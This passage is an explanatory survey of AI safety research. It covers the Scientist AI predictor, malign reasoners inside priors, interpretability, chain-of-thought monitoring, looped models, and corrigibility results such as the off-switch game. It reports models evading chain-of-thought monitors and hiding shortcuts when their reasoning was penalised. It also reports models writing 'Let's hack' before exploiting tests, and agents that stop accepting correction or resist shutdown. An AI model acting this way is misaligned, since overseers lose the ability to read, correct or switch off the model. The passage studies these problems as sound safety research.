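The designers choose the Predictor's target, but the network learns its own procedure for reaching it. Two networks could give the same answer to every training question and still differ on a new one. In the worst case, a network might contain a process with its own aim that answers honestly except on the few questions that matter for that aim.

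Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process could operate in two ways, both difficult. It could work through the Explainer's statements, where people could find it. For the toxin query, for example, the Explainer might generate the statement that the user is a licensed chemist, which would lower the estimate of harm. The Predictor would then have to give that statement a high probability, and training penalises probabilities that don't fit its other answers. The process could instead maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, which the objective also penalises and the theorem is meant to cover.

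The penalty may be small, though. If one training query in a million bears on a particular plan, an error of 10 bits on each of those queries adds only 0.00001 bits to the average loss. Direct answers also come without explanation, and Bengio and colleagues accept that a network may hold beliefs it can't express in words. Examining the network's internal workings might reveal some of these beliefs.

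Another weak point, according to Bengio, is that the meaning of a statement might drift during training. A network could give well-calibrated probabilities for "harm" while using the word to mean something slightly different. He suggests checking the network's usage against that of an ordinary language model.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

Suppose depositors will empty a bank if a trusted system forecasts a chance of failure above 50%. The bank has a 90% chance of failing if they empty it and a 5% chance if they don't. A forecast of either 5% or 90% would therefore be correct.

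The Scientist AI deals with this by separating the Predictor from the decision to publish. The Predictor estimates what would happen if the system announced any given number. The surrounding code then looks for a number that would still be right after it was announced. If there are several, the code follows a written rule that people can inspect, such as choosing the safest. In this example, it would announce 5%.

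The outcome depends on the rule for choosing a forecast. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the forecast that commits to the least about the future. If that is the less certain forecast, the system would announce 90%, and the bank would probably fail. So someone has to decide what the forecast should bring about, though others can at least inspect that decision.

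Sometimes no forecast is right. If drivers avoid a road whenever the predicted chance of a jam is above 50%, the real chance might be 10% after a forecast above 50% and 80% after any other. The code would announce 50%, the number with the smallest error, even though the Predictor's estimate of the chance of a jam after that announcement is 80%. Fornasiere and colleagues also note that getting accurate answers to these what-if questions is an open problem.

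### From predictor to agent

A predictor with no goals can still be used to build an agent. A short program could use it to estimate each possible action's chance of achieving some goal, then take the action with the highest chance. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio described building such an agent as the next stage after the guardrail.

An agent trained separately could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent that searches through 100,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass. Bengio called a fully adversarial contest of this kind hopeless for the guardrail. He proposes training the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and keeping the agent from optimising hard where the guardrail is uncertain. The published theorem doesn't cover this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*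 (2026) also excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes from the safety case.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay, points out that the system could cause trouble without any such program. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the best plan might include building an AI agent. The guardrail should withhold that plan if it predicts enough added harm, but safety then depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

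The essay also objects that a system that never acts might end up less capable than one that does, because observing that two things occur together does not establish which causes the other, and the usual remedy is to intervene. This overstates the limits on what the Predictor can learn, since its data would include the results of experiments that people have already run. But if two theories fit all those results, the Predictor will average over them without trying to find out which is right. People, or the surrounding code, would have to run the next experiment and add the result.

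### Reasoners inside hypotheses

Even a network that reproduced the posterior perfectly might not be safe, because the posterior could be misleading. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how this could happen in a 2016 blog post titled *What does the universal prior actually look like?* Solomonoff's prior gives weight to every program, and some short programs simulate a universe with simple laws. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes and work out that somebody elsewhere is making predictions with a mixture of programs. They could arrange for their universe's output to match the data that the predictor receives. The program simulating their universe would then gain weight, and they could change its output when a false prediction would serve their goals.

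Such a roundabout program can outweigh a direct explanation. In *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020), Christiano explains this with a clumsy programming language in which every character has to appear ten times. Suppose the right hypothesis would take 100 characters in a sensible language. It would take 1,000 if written directly in the clumsy one. But a program could first define the sensible language, in perhaps 300 characters, and then state the hypothesis in 100. If each character halves a program's weight, the indirect version starts with 2⁶⁰⁰ times as much weight as the direct one.

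A reasoner with good judgment can serve the same purpose as the sensible language. If the designer's prior is poor, a hypothesis that contains a better reasoner may predict the data better than any direct explanation of similar length. The reasoner's accurate predictions are no evidence about its goals, since a reasoner that intends to mislead later can predict honestly until then.

The story about other universes is speculative, and simulating one would take far more computing power than any real network has. Christiano thought a similar problem could still arise in practice, because neural networks also cover a very broad class of hypotheses under a prior that nobody would choose on reflection.

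Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If such a model came to dominate the posterior, they expect people to find it in the Explainer's statements. They also expect the posterior to give that agent's harmful acts a high probability, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

This reply is good for a hypothesis about a malicious agent in the world, such as a hacker who forged some of the records. It is much weaker if the reasoner itself generates the hypothesis's probabilities, because the reasoner can then assign harm a low probability. The theorem wouldn't detect this, since it uses the posterior to decide which predictors are dangerous, and a posterior influenced by the reasoner would classify harmful answers as safe.

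The design therefore depends on the prior being neutral. Bengio and colleagues argue that mechanisms able to support a difficult, harmful plan should take up only a small part of a broad prior. Christiano's argument gives a reason to doubt that their share would stay small once data arrive. He suggested looking for a better prior, partly by learning from human judgments about which hypotheses are plausible, so that good explanations would get enough weight without a reasoner to find them. LawZero could try this because the design does not require a prior that favours short programs.

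## What humans can read of the reasoning

The designers of the Scientist AI would know which answers its network should approximate, but not how the trained network reaches them. If the procedure itself were fixed, an overseer could read every rule the agent follows, an advantage that Arbital's known-algorithm agent partly relies on. But the overseer could know every rule and still have no idea what the agent is computing with them.

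### A known rule with unreadable contents

Suppose a puddle under an outdoor pump can come from a cracked seal or from rain. Each has a 10% chance, independently of the other, and a puddle forms if either occurs, so the chance of a puddle is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. If an inspector finds a puddle, the probability of a crack rises from 10% to 0.10 / 0.19 = 53%. If a weather report then confirms that it rained, the probability falls back to 10%. This is easy to explain, because the rain accounts for the puddle, so the puddle is no longer evidence of a crack.

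A Bayesian network with a million variables would follow the same rule. If each variable has at most three direct influences, the tables hold up to eight million numbers, which would take about three months to read at one per second without a break. Someone who read them all might still not understand a single conclusion, because one piece of evidence can affect a probability along thousands of paths, some raising it and others lowering it. An engineer could check any multiplication along the way and still be unable to explain the result on one page.

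Programs that learn a network from data sometimes add hidden variables to improve the fit. These variables have tables of numbers but no names, so the engineer learns nothing about pumps from seeing that variable 48,211 is probably true.

If the updating is exact, the engineer knows in advance that the order of the evidence can't matter and that any error must come from the prior, the tables, the data or a bug. A fixed rule therefore narrows the search for a fault, even in a network that nobody can read. A language model comes with neither guarantee. By contrast, an agent that edits its own code may have a program that engineers can read line by line but that keeps getting longer.

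### Recovering a method that training found

Researchers can sometimes work out in full a method that a network discovered in training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which is arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30% of the possible sums. The network first memorised those and failed on the rest. After thousands more rounds of training, it got the rest right too, so it had found a general method that nobody had given it.

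By examining the network's weights and internal activity, they found that it was using trigonometry. It places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. An ordinary 12-hour clock is enough to show how this works for 8 + 5:

1. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine and sine are −0.50 and −0.87 for 8, and −0.87 and 0.50 for 5.
2. The cosine of the combined angle is the product of the cosines minus the product of the sines, which is 0.87. A similar formula gives a sine of 0.50. These belong to an angle of 30°, or 1 o'clock.
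3. Each possible answer gets a score, which is the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The right answer scores 1.
4. The network repeats the calculation with different angles per hour and adds up the scores.

The last step is there because neighbouring answers get similar scores on a single circle. The table shows the effect of a second circle that uses 150° per hour.

| Possible answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
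|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 or 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The right answer leads by only 0.13 with one circle and by 1 with two. On a 113-hour clock, one circle would give a lead of about 0.0015, and the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five circles. They confirmed their account by editing the network. Removing the five frequencies it relied on made its answers much worse, while removing the others improved them slightly.

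This network had one layer and one task, and mathematicians already knew the method it used. Large language models have been far harder to explain. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which had hoped to explain such networks fully, turned to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating a network's internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on this technique, but the team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A translation may also show what a model is representing at some moment but not how it got from the evidence to its answer.

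### Why people can read some of it anyway

Language models also write readable text, called a chain of thought, on the way to an answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025), a large group of researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere recommended that developers use this text to watch for misbehaviour. The paper argues that this could work because models can't do some tasks without writing out steps, and they often write out steps on easier tasks too.

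A transformer passes each token (a word or part of one) up through a stack of layers. Later tokens can draw on what the network computed for earlier ones, but information only moves up the stack, so the model has to write a token and read it back in to use a result from the top layer at the bottom.

Suppose the stack has 100 layers and each layer can do one step of a calculation. A problem that takes 1,000 steps, each dependent on the one before, needs at least ten trips up the stack, so intermediate results must pass through the text at least nine times. If the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens, each token of that text carries at most 17.6 bits, while the state inside the network may consist of thousands of numbers.

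People aren't guaranteed to understand a model's chain of thought, but Korbak and colleagues expect that they usually can, because models first learn from human writing and tend to keep using words in their ordinary senses. A chain of thought is also under less pressure to look good than an answer is. If developers reward only the outcome, a model gains nothing directly by leaving a bad intention out of its reasoning. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

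*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, from coverage, whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer. A chain of thought can be legible and still have poor coverage. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

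Those figures may make the written reasoning look less faithful than it is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Still, an overseer who wants to know whether a model used a leaked answer needs the model to mention that answer in its written reasoning.

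More text doesn't always help an automated monitor either. Exame also reports a simulation in which the UK AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check records of another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI published the result but didn't explain why the monitor did worse or say how many records were involved. In other experiments, the chain of thought has helped monitors catch problems. The result is a reason to test a monitor with and without the chain of thought before relying on it.

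### What happens when training judges the text

Korbak and colleagues warned that several ordinary development choices could make chains of thought less useful. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answers might let the text drift away from readable English. Developers might train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or more polite. Even if they judge only the final answers, the pressure to make those look good can also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. New architectures could also let models reason for longer without writing.

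*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) gives a clear example of the damage that direct training can do. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A model can avoid a penalty of this kind either by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. An overseer who counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have seen 100 cases fall to 39 and might have concluded that the training had worked. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

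Korbak and colleagues accept that training a model with some feedback on its reasoning might make it reason more safely, and that a large improvement in alignment could justify a small loss of monitorability. But the improvement would be hard to measure, because the training would change the text that overseers use to measure it.

### Looping instead of writing

The warning about architectures became topical in September 2026, when the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released two days later, used recurrent depth, also known as looping. An ordinary transformer passes its internal state through each layer once before writing a token, while a looped transformer passes it through some layers more than once.

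Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, explains looped models using the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs through its 22 layers twice, for 44 steps per token. In his example of ordinary written reasoning, a model looks for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21. It writes that 5 and 5 give 25, and then that 3 and 7 work. A looped model could in principle reject 5 and 5 during one pass, find 3 and 7 during the next, and write only the answer. The rejected guess would then exist only as numbers in the model's internal state.

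That state also carries far more information between passes than a single token could, which makes looping useful but the reasoning harder for people to follow. But a conventional model with 44 different layers would have just as many hidden steps. Looping mainly reduces the storage needed for the extra depth, because the second pass reuses the first one's weights.

Looping doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, since running 22 layers twice takes about as much computing as running 44 layers once. Raschka describes a September 2026 study called SMELT that compared looped and conventional networks with about the same computing per token, number of parameters and memory for earlier tokens. The study estimated that the looped design needed 6.8% to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. In another experiment, looping hardly changed how much a model could memorise but improved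 its results on mathematics problems with several steps. Fortune (2026) reported that looping can also reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, which would be possible if a smaller looped model did the work of a larger conventional one.

OpenAI had not confirmed the report when Raschka wrote, but he thought it was very likely true. He also thought better training data and methods contributed more to Astra's performance than looping did.

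Critics worried mainly about future models. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI-risk nonprofit Redwood Research. Shlegeris did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but warned that OpenAI could "massively increase the recurrence" later. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, feared that models would eventually do almost all their reasoning internally. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought laws might be necessary to stop AI companies from competing in this direction.

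OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is a good answer about Astra. If GPT-4 performed 100 steps per token, Astra would perform at most 200, and a chain of 10,000 dependent steps would have to pass through the text at least 49 times, compared with 99 for GPT-4. The reply is a weaker answer to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, because a model that looped 100 layers 50 times would perform 5,000 steps per token, and the same chain would need to pass through the text only once.

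Cost might discourage developers from going that far, since 50 loops take about 50 times as much computing per token as one. Nanbeige's developers found that even a third pass wasn't worth the expense. But in a 2025 experiment that Raschka describes, a 3.5-billion-parameter model kept improving at mathematics and programming beyond eight loops. A developer might therefore pay for many loops on difficult problems, where overseers can most expect the reasoning to appear in writing.

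### What OpenAI found in its own models

Raschka doubts that looping is a major cause of hidden reasoning. Astra reaches the same accuracy as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer tokens, but more capable models generally need fewer tokens because they make fewer false starts. A smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and Raschka doesn't think this difference makes Sol much less interpretable.

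Besides a decline in the length of the reasoning, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI thinks this risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

The same document describes Astra as better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. This is encouraging but hard to separate from the other finding, because a model may also get fewer flags if its reasoning gives monitors less evidence. OpenAI later added to the document that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable.

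OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how to write its own reasoning. High controllability is undesirable here because a model that can shape the text at will could also shape it to mislead. In March 2026 OpenAI had found that reasoning models struggled to do this, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Six months later the position had changed a great deal. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

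| Model | Followed instructions about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra also needs its chain of thought less often. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without one were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable completed 10% of the tasks this way, Astra would complete about 49%.

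Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki (2026) explained in *An Alien Mind* why this matters to OpenAI. The company has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring to check how a model's training carries over to new situations, and has tried not to train the reasoning itself. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly to avoid pressure to make the text look acceptable. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any.

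OpenAI's follow-up study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), examines why the company's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra have become better at reasoning without a chain of thought and at controlling their chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. Some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower perplexity in the base model, the network before any further training.

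Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. It is 2 raised to the power of the model's logarithmic loss in bits per token, so a loss of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8. By this account, a network that predicts better also needs to write less, even if nobody has tried to make its reasoning opaque. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and calls on all the leading companies to publish these figures for their own models.

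In September Pachocki attributed the decline to causes that did not depend on architectural changes. Tomek Korbak, joint first author of the 2025 paper and then at OpenAI, similarly thought it was a by-product of more intelligent models, according to Gizmodo. The November study supports them on the importance of better pretraining, but it also found that some architectural changes contribute. So a ban on looping might slow the decline without stopping it.

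Both of OpenAI's measures are indirect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily intend to deceive. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their text were no better at getting past monitors. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fits that forecast. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests.

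The trend also appears in tests outside OpenAI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models, many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Paying for readable reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Developers can give overseers more to read by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can sometimes match a larger model that reasons briefly. But the smaller model needs more computing to get the same result, and a company that answers millions of requests a day would pay for the extra tokens on every request.

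Further training may also help, provided that it doesn't teach a model to satisfy a monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. If a model answers yes and no equally often, its reasoning can provide from 0 bits of information, when it gives no clue to the answer, to 1 bit, when it always settles the answer. The reward requires neither a monitor nor a label for good behaviour, so it doesn't penalise a model for writing about misconduct.

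They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because earlier training had compressed it. All three became easier to monitor. In models without this problem, the training made it easier for monitors to predict unsafe responses. The result is promising, but the reward measures only whether the text predicts the output. A model could write a consistent argument for its answer but have reached it another way, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did when it used a hint.

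Companies also have to decide how much readability they are willing to lose. Korbak and colleagues suggested that developers publish monitorability results and consider going back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning becomes too hard to monitor during training. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, and people on both sides of the Astra dispute had signed it, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). In an open letter, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who have all since left OpenAI, called for a stricter rule, under which companies would not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety. OpenAI has said it won't accept further degradation "beyond a limit", but Gizmodo found no explanation of how the company would define that limit.

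## Whether humans can still correct the agent

An overseer who finds a fault in an agent's reasoning still has to get the agent to change. An agent that rewrites its own method may stop responding to correction. An agent that keeps strictly to Bayes's rule may also stop deferring to people, because it becomes sure that it knows what they want.

### Losing the ability to learn from correction

In their 2026 paper on agentic safety, Wang, Dorchen and Jin call an agent teachable if it can still take in new human information after any series of self-modifications that its approval rule permits. The information might be a correction, a new restriction or a new goal, and it must affect the agent's later decisions in general, not just the case that prompted it. Tests of present behaviour don't measure teachability.

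Their simplest example, the learner that gradually stops responding to correction, is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the pump inspector rejects every pump whose probability of a crack is above some cutoff. A cutoff of 20% saves the factory the most money, but an engineer wants 5% because some of the pumps go to hospitals. After each batch, the inspector adjusts its cutoff:

change in cutoff = a × (20% − cutoff) + b × (5% − cutoff)

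The cutoff settles at the weighted average of the two targets, where a is the weight on savings and b is the weight on the engineer's corrections. Suppose a stays at 0.4 while the inspector edits its update rule four times, halving b each time.

| Weight on correction (b) | Where the cutoff settles | Effect of one correction on a cutoff of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12.5% | −6.0 points |
| 0.2 | 15.0% | −3.0 points |
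| 0.1 | 17.0% | −1.5 points |
| 0.05 | 18.3% | −0.75 points |
| 0.025 | 19.1% | −0.4 points |

Each edit brings the cutoff closer to the most profitable one, so an approval rule based only on savings would accept all four. The inspector still estimates the probability of a crack as well as before, but a correction now has a sixteenth of its original effect.

Edits to the agent's representations can do similar damage. If savings don't depend on where a pump is going, the inspector might delete the destination from its records to save memory. The engineer's corrections about hospital pumps would then look like noise, because the inspector's data would no longer distinguish those pumps from others. A learner that is too flexible may also fail to apply corrections to other pumps. If the engineer corrects 20 verdicts, a learner with a simple rule has to change the rule, but a very flexible one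 can memorise the 20 serial numbers and judge all other pumps as before.

The agent could also edit its approval rule to reject any change that would make the agent easier to correct, since such changes tend to lower its score. None of these edits requires an intention to resist people. Wang and colleagues call the result structural incorrigibility, to distinguish it from the more familiar idea of an agent that doesn't want people to correct it.

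Wang and colleagues' own evidence that this happens is weak. They trained a classifier on artificial data and compared a version that stopped after a fixed amount of training with one that received 2.4 times as much. The two were almost equally accurate on familiar data, at 91.7% and 91.5%. Both then received the same small batch of corrections, which raised accuracy on similar unseen examples by 0.50 percentage points in the first version and 0.44 in the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it could easily be due to chance because the reported spread around each figure is 0.3 to 0.4 points. Neither version edited its own update rule. They present the study as an illustration, and better support comes from the research they cite on loss of plasticity, in which neural networks that keep learning gradually become worse at learning anything new, even when they can't modify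 themselves.

### Protecting the channel for correction

As their main safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose adding a minimum teachability requirement to approval rules such as Two-Gate. Before accepting an edit, the system would give the edited agent a standard batch of corrections and measure how much the agent changed. If the pump inspector had to move its cutoff by at least 4 points in response to a correction, the first halving of b would fail the test. The system could also check in simulation whether the agent can unlearn a behaviour from a limited number of examples, and whether its representations still contain concepts such as deception.

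Wang and colleagues would also reserve some of the agent's capacity for correction, so that ordinary training for reward couldn't use it up. In a neural network, this could be a set of adjustable weights that change only in response to human feedback. If the agent still fell below the floor, engineers could reset part of the network or add fresh capacity. These measures would make the agent somewhat less efficient, which Wang and colleagues compare to keeping a braking distance.

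Like the gates in Two-Gate, the floor needs protection from the agent's edits. Wang and colleagues suggest hardware limits, external approval, or software the agent can't alter. They also want developers to publish the results of these tests alongside the usual safety evaluations.

Hard limits on what the agent can do work even if it learns nothing, and Wang and colleagues say they are often the best immediate defence. But if a limit only stops the inspector from shipping pumps with a risk above 20%, the inspector can't learn from it that hospitals need a limit of 5%.

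A harder problem is that the tests measure how far a correction moves an agent, but not whether it should have moved. An inspector that obeyed a thief's corrections as readily as the engineer's would do well on them. An agent that learns properly will also move less as it gathers evidence. If the inspector averages equally reliable reports, the tenth report moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward that report, and the thousandth moves it a thousandth of the way. Strict Bayesian updating can therefore make an agent less sensitive to each correction even if the agent never edits itself.

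### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when an agent would let a person switch it off. The agent can take an action whose value to the person, U, could be positive or negative. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows U. The agent can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

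A sensible person will allow the action when U is positive and veto it otherwise, so waiting yields U or zero, whichever is larger. If the agent doesn't wait, the best it can do is act when the average value is positive. The gain from deferring is therefore:

gain = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

Suppose the agent's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1. The table shows the gain for different amounts of uncertainty, first with a person who never errs and then with one who makes the wrong choice 2% of the time.

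| Standard deviation | Chance that a veto is right | Gain, no human errors | Gain, 2% human errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | −0.016 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | −0.020 |

At a standard deviation of 2, the agent has a good reason to wait, because nearly a third of the time the person will prevent something harmful. As the agent learns what the person wants, the standard deviation shrinks, and at 0.5 the reason has almost disappeared. The gain from waiting is never negative if the person is perfectly reliable and waiting carries no penalty. But at 0.5, a penalty of 0.01 or a person who errs 2% of the time would be enough to make the agent act without asking.

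Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same tension when they modeled human error more realistically, with people making fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

Later work relaxed or spelled out the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that normal distributions are typically unrealistic here. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together guarantee that an agent of this type will obey a shutdown request, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows everything the person has observed. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who presses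 the switch because of something the agent hasn't seen.

If the agent's beliefs are accurate, the decline in deference does little harm. At a standard deviation of 0.5, people lose only 0.004 on average when the agent doesn't ask. The danger is an agent that is confident and wrong, since it will be just as unwilling to wait as an accurate one.

Designers could try to prevent this by keeping the agent unsure. Wang and colleagues propose something similar, making uncertainty about human goals a permanent part of the agent that it can't modify. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the exact Bayesian posterior. If designers make it treat everything a customer does as barely informative, it will defer readily but often propose the wrong action. The loss is larger when the agent has more actions to choose from.

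### Fully updated deference

An agent that is unsure what people want may also have a better option than letting them switch it off. Suppose it thinks that people have one of three incompatible goals, each equally likely, and that fully achieving the right one is worth 100 points. If it picks a goal at random, it can expect about 33 points. If it lets people switch it off, they will pursue the right goal themselves and achieve 60. If these were its only options, it should accept the shutdown. But if it can stay on, learn which goal is right and then pursue it more skilfully than people could, it might achieve 95. It would then have a reason to resist being switched off until it had finished learning, and no reason to defer to people afterwards.

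Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the agent in their game learn about U only from the person's use of the switch. They had already warned that an agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and decide for itself.

If one of the three goals is the human one, people also do better when the agent stays on (95 versus 60), but the outcome is bad if none of them is. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It needs people at first to tell it the colour, but once it learns that the answer is red, it has nothing more to learn from them. The AI was genuinely uncertain, but only about the colour, and people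 objected to its making the paperclips at all.

The article also reports an exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, and Stuart Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley works on agents that learn human goals. Russell argued that writing a rule for learning human values is much easier than writing down the values themselves. He compared it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that this was progress towards an AI that nobody would need to switch off. However, he thought it did nothing to make an off switch work, because an agent that had learned the wrong goal would still pursue it, even though the learning rule was about humans.

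Russell also argued that the AI would let people switch it off, since it would start from a weak prior and converge only gradually. This is a good reply while the agent is still learning, which might take a long time, but it depends on the prior covering what people actually want. Defenders of the approach say that the problem of fully updated deference is the same as the problem of a wrong prior. That seems right, but the problem still matters just as much, because people want an off switch mainly in case the designers got something like the prior wrong.

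### What a wrong prior does to obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates robots that infer a person's preferences from a series of orders, some of them poor. A robot with an accurate model does better than one that always obeys, because it learns to ignore the poor orders. It obeys less over time, until it follows an order only when the order is the best one.

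The result can reverse when the robot's model omits something the person cares about. Suppose a delivery agent assumes that only time and tolls matter. Three routes take 40, 50 and 60 minutes and cost $2, $3 and $4 in tolls. The owner orders the middle route because it avoids a school. No weighting of time and tolls makes the middle route the single best choice, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and takes another route. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed too little and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

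They also found that a maximum-likelihood robot, which ignores its prior and uses whichever preferences best explain the orders so far, was more correctable than the exact Bayesian robot. If any robot that infers preferences would follow a person's first order, this one will too. It also makes the same choices if it is wrong about how error-prone the person is, because that mistake only changes the scale of its estimated preferences, not which action looks best. The Bayesian robot weighs the orders against its prior, so the same mistake can change what it does. For a designer who wants correctability, this is a reason not to require exact updating.

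The maximum-likelihood robot can also detect some gaps in its model. It obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks how often it would have obeyed if each had been the first order it received. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In simulations, this protected the robot when its model lacked features and did no harm when none were missing.

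*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how the test can fail. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent learns a person's goals by working with them. Suppose a programming error makes the robot give a good action and a bad one the same label. Whenever the person orders the good action, the robot records the shared label and concludes that it predicted the order perfectly. After the trial period, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders.

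Carey also gives a game in which a single wrong sign removes the agent's reason to obey. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, the agent's code has the sign wrong, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the faulty agent takes the risky action whatever it believes about the person. The person then loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since no action is worth more than 2, the person does worse on average than with no agent at all.

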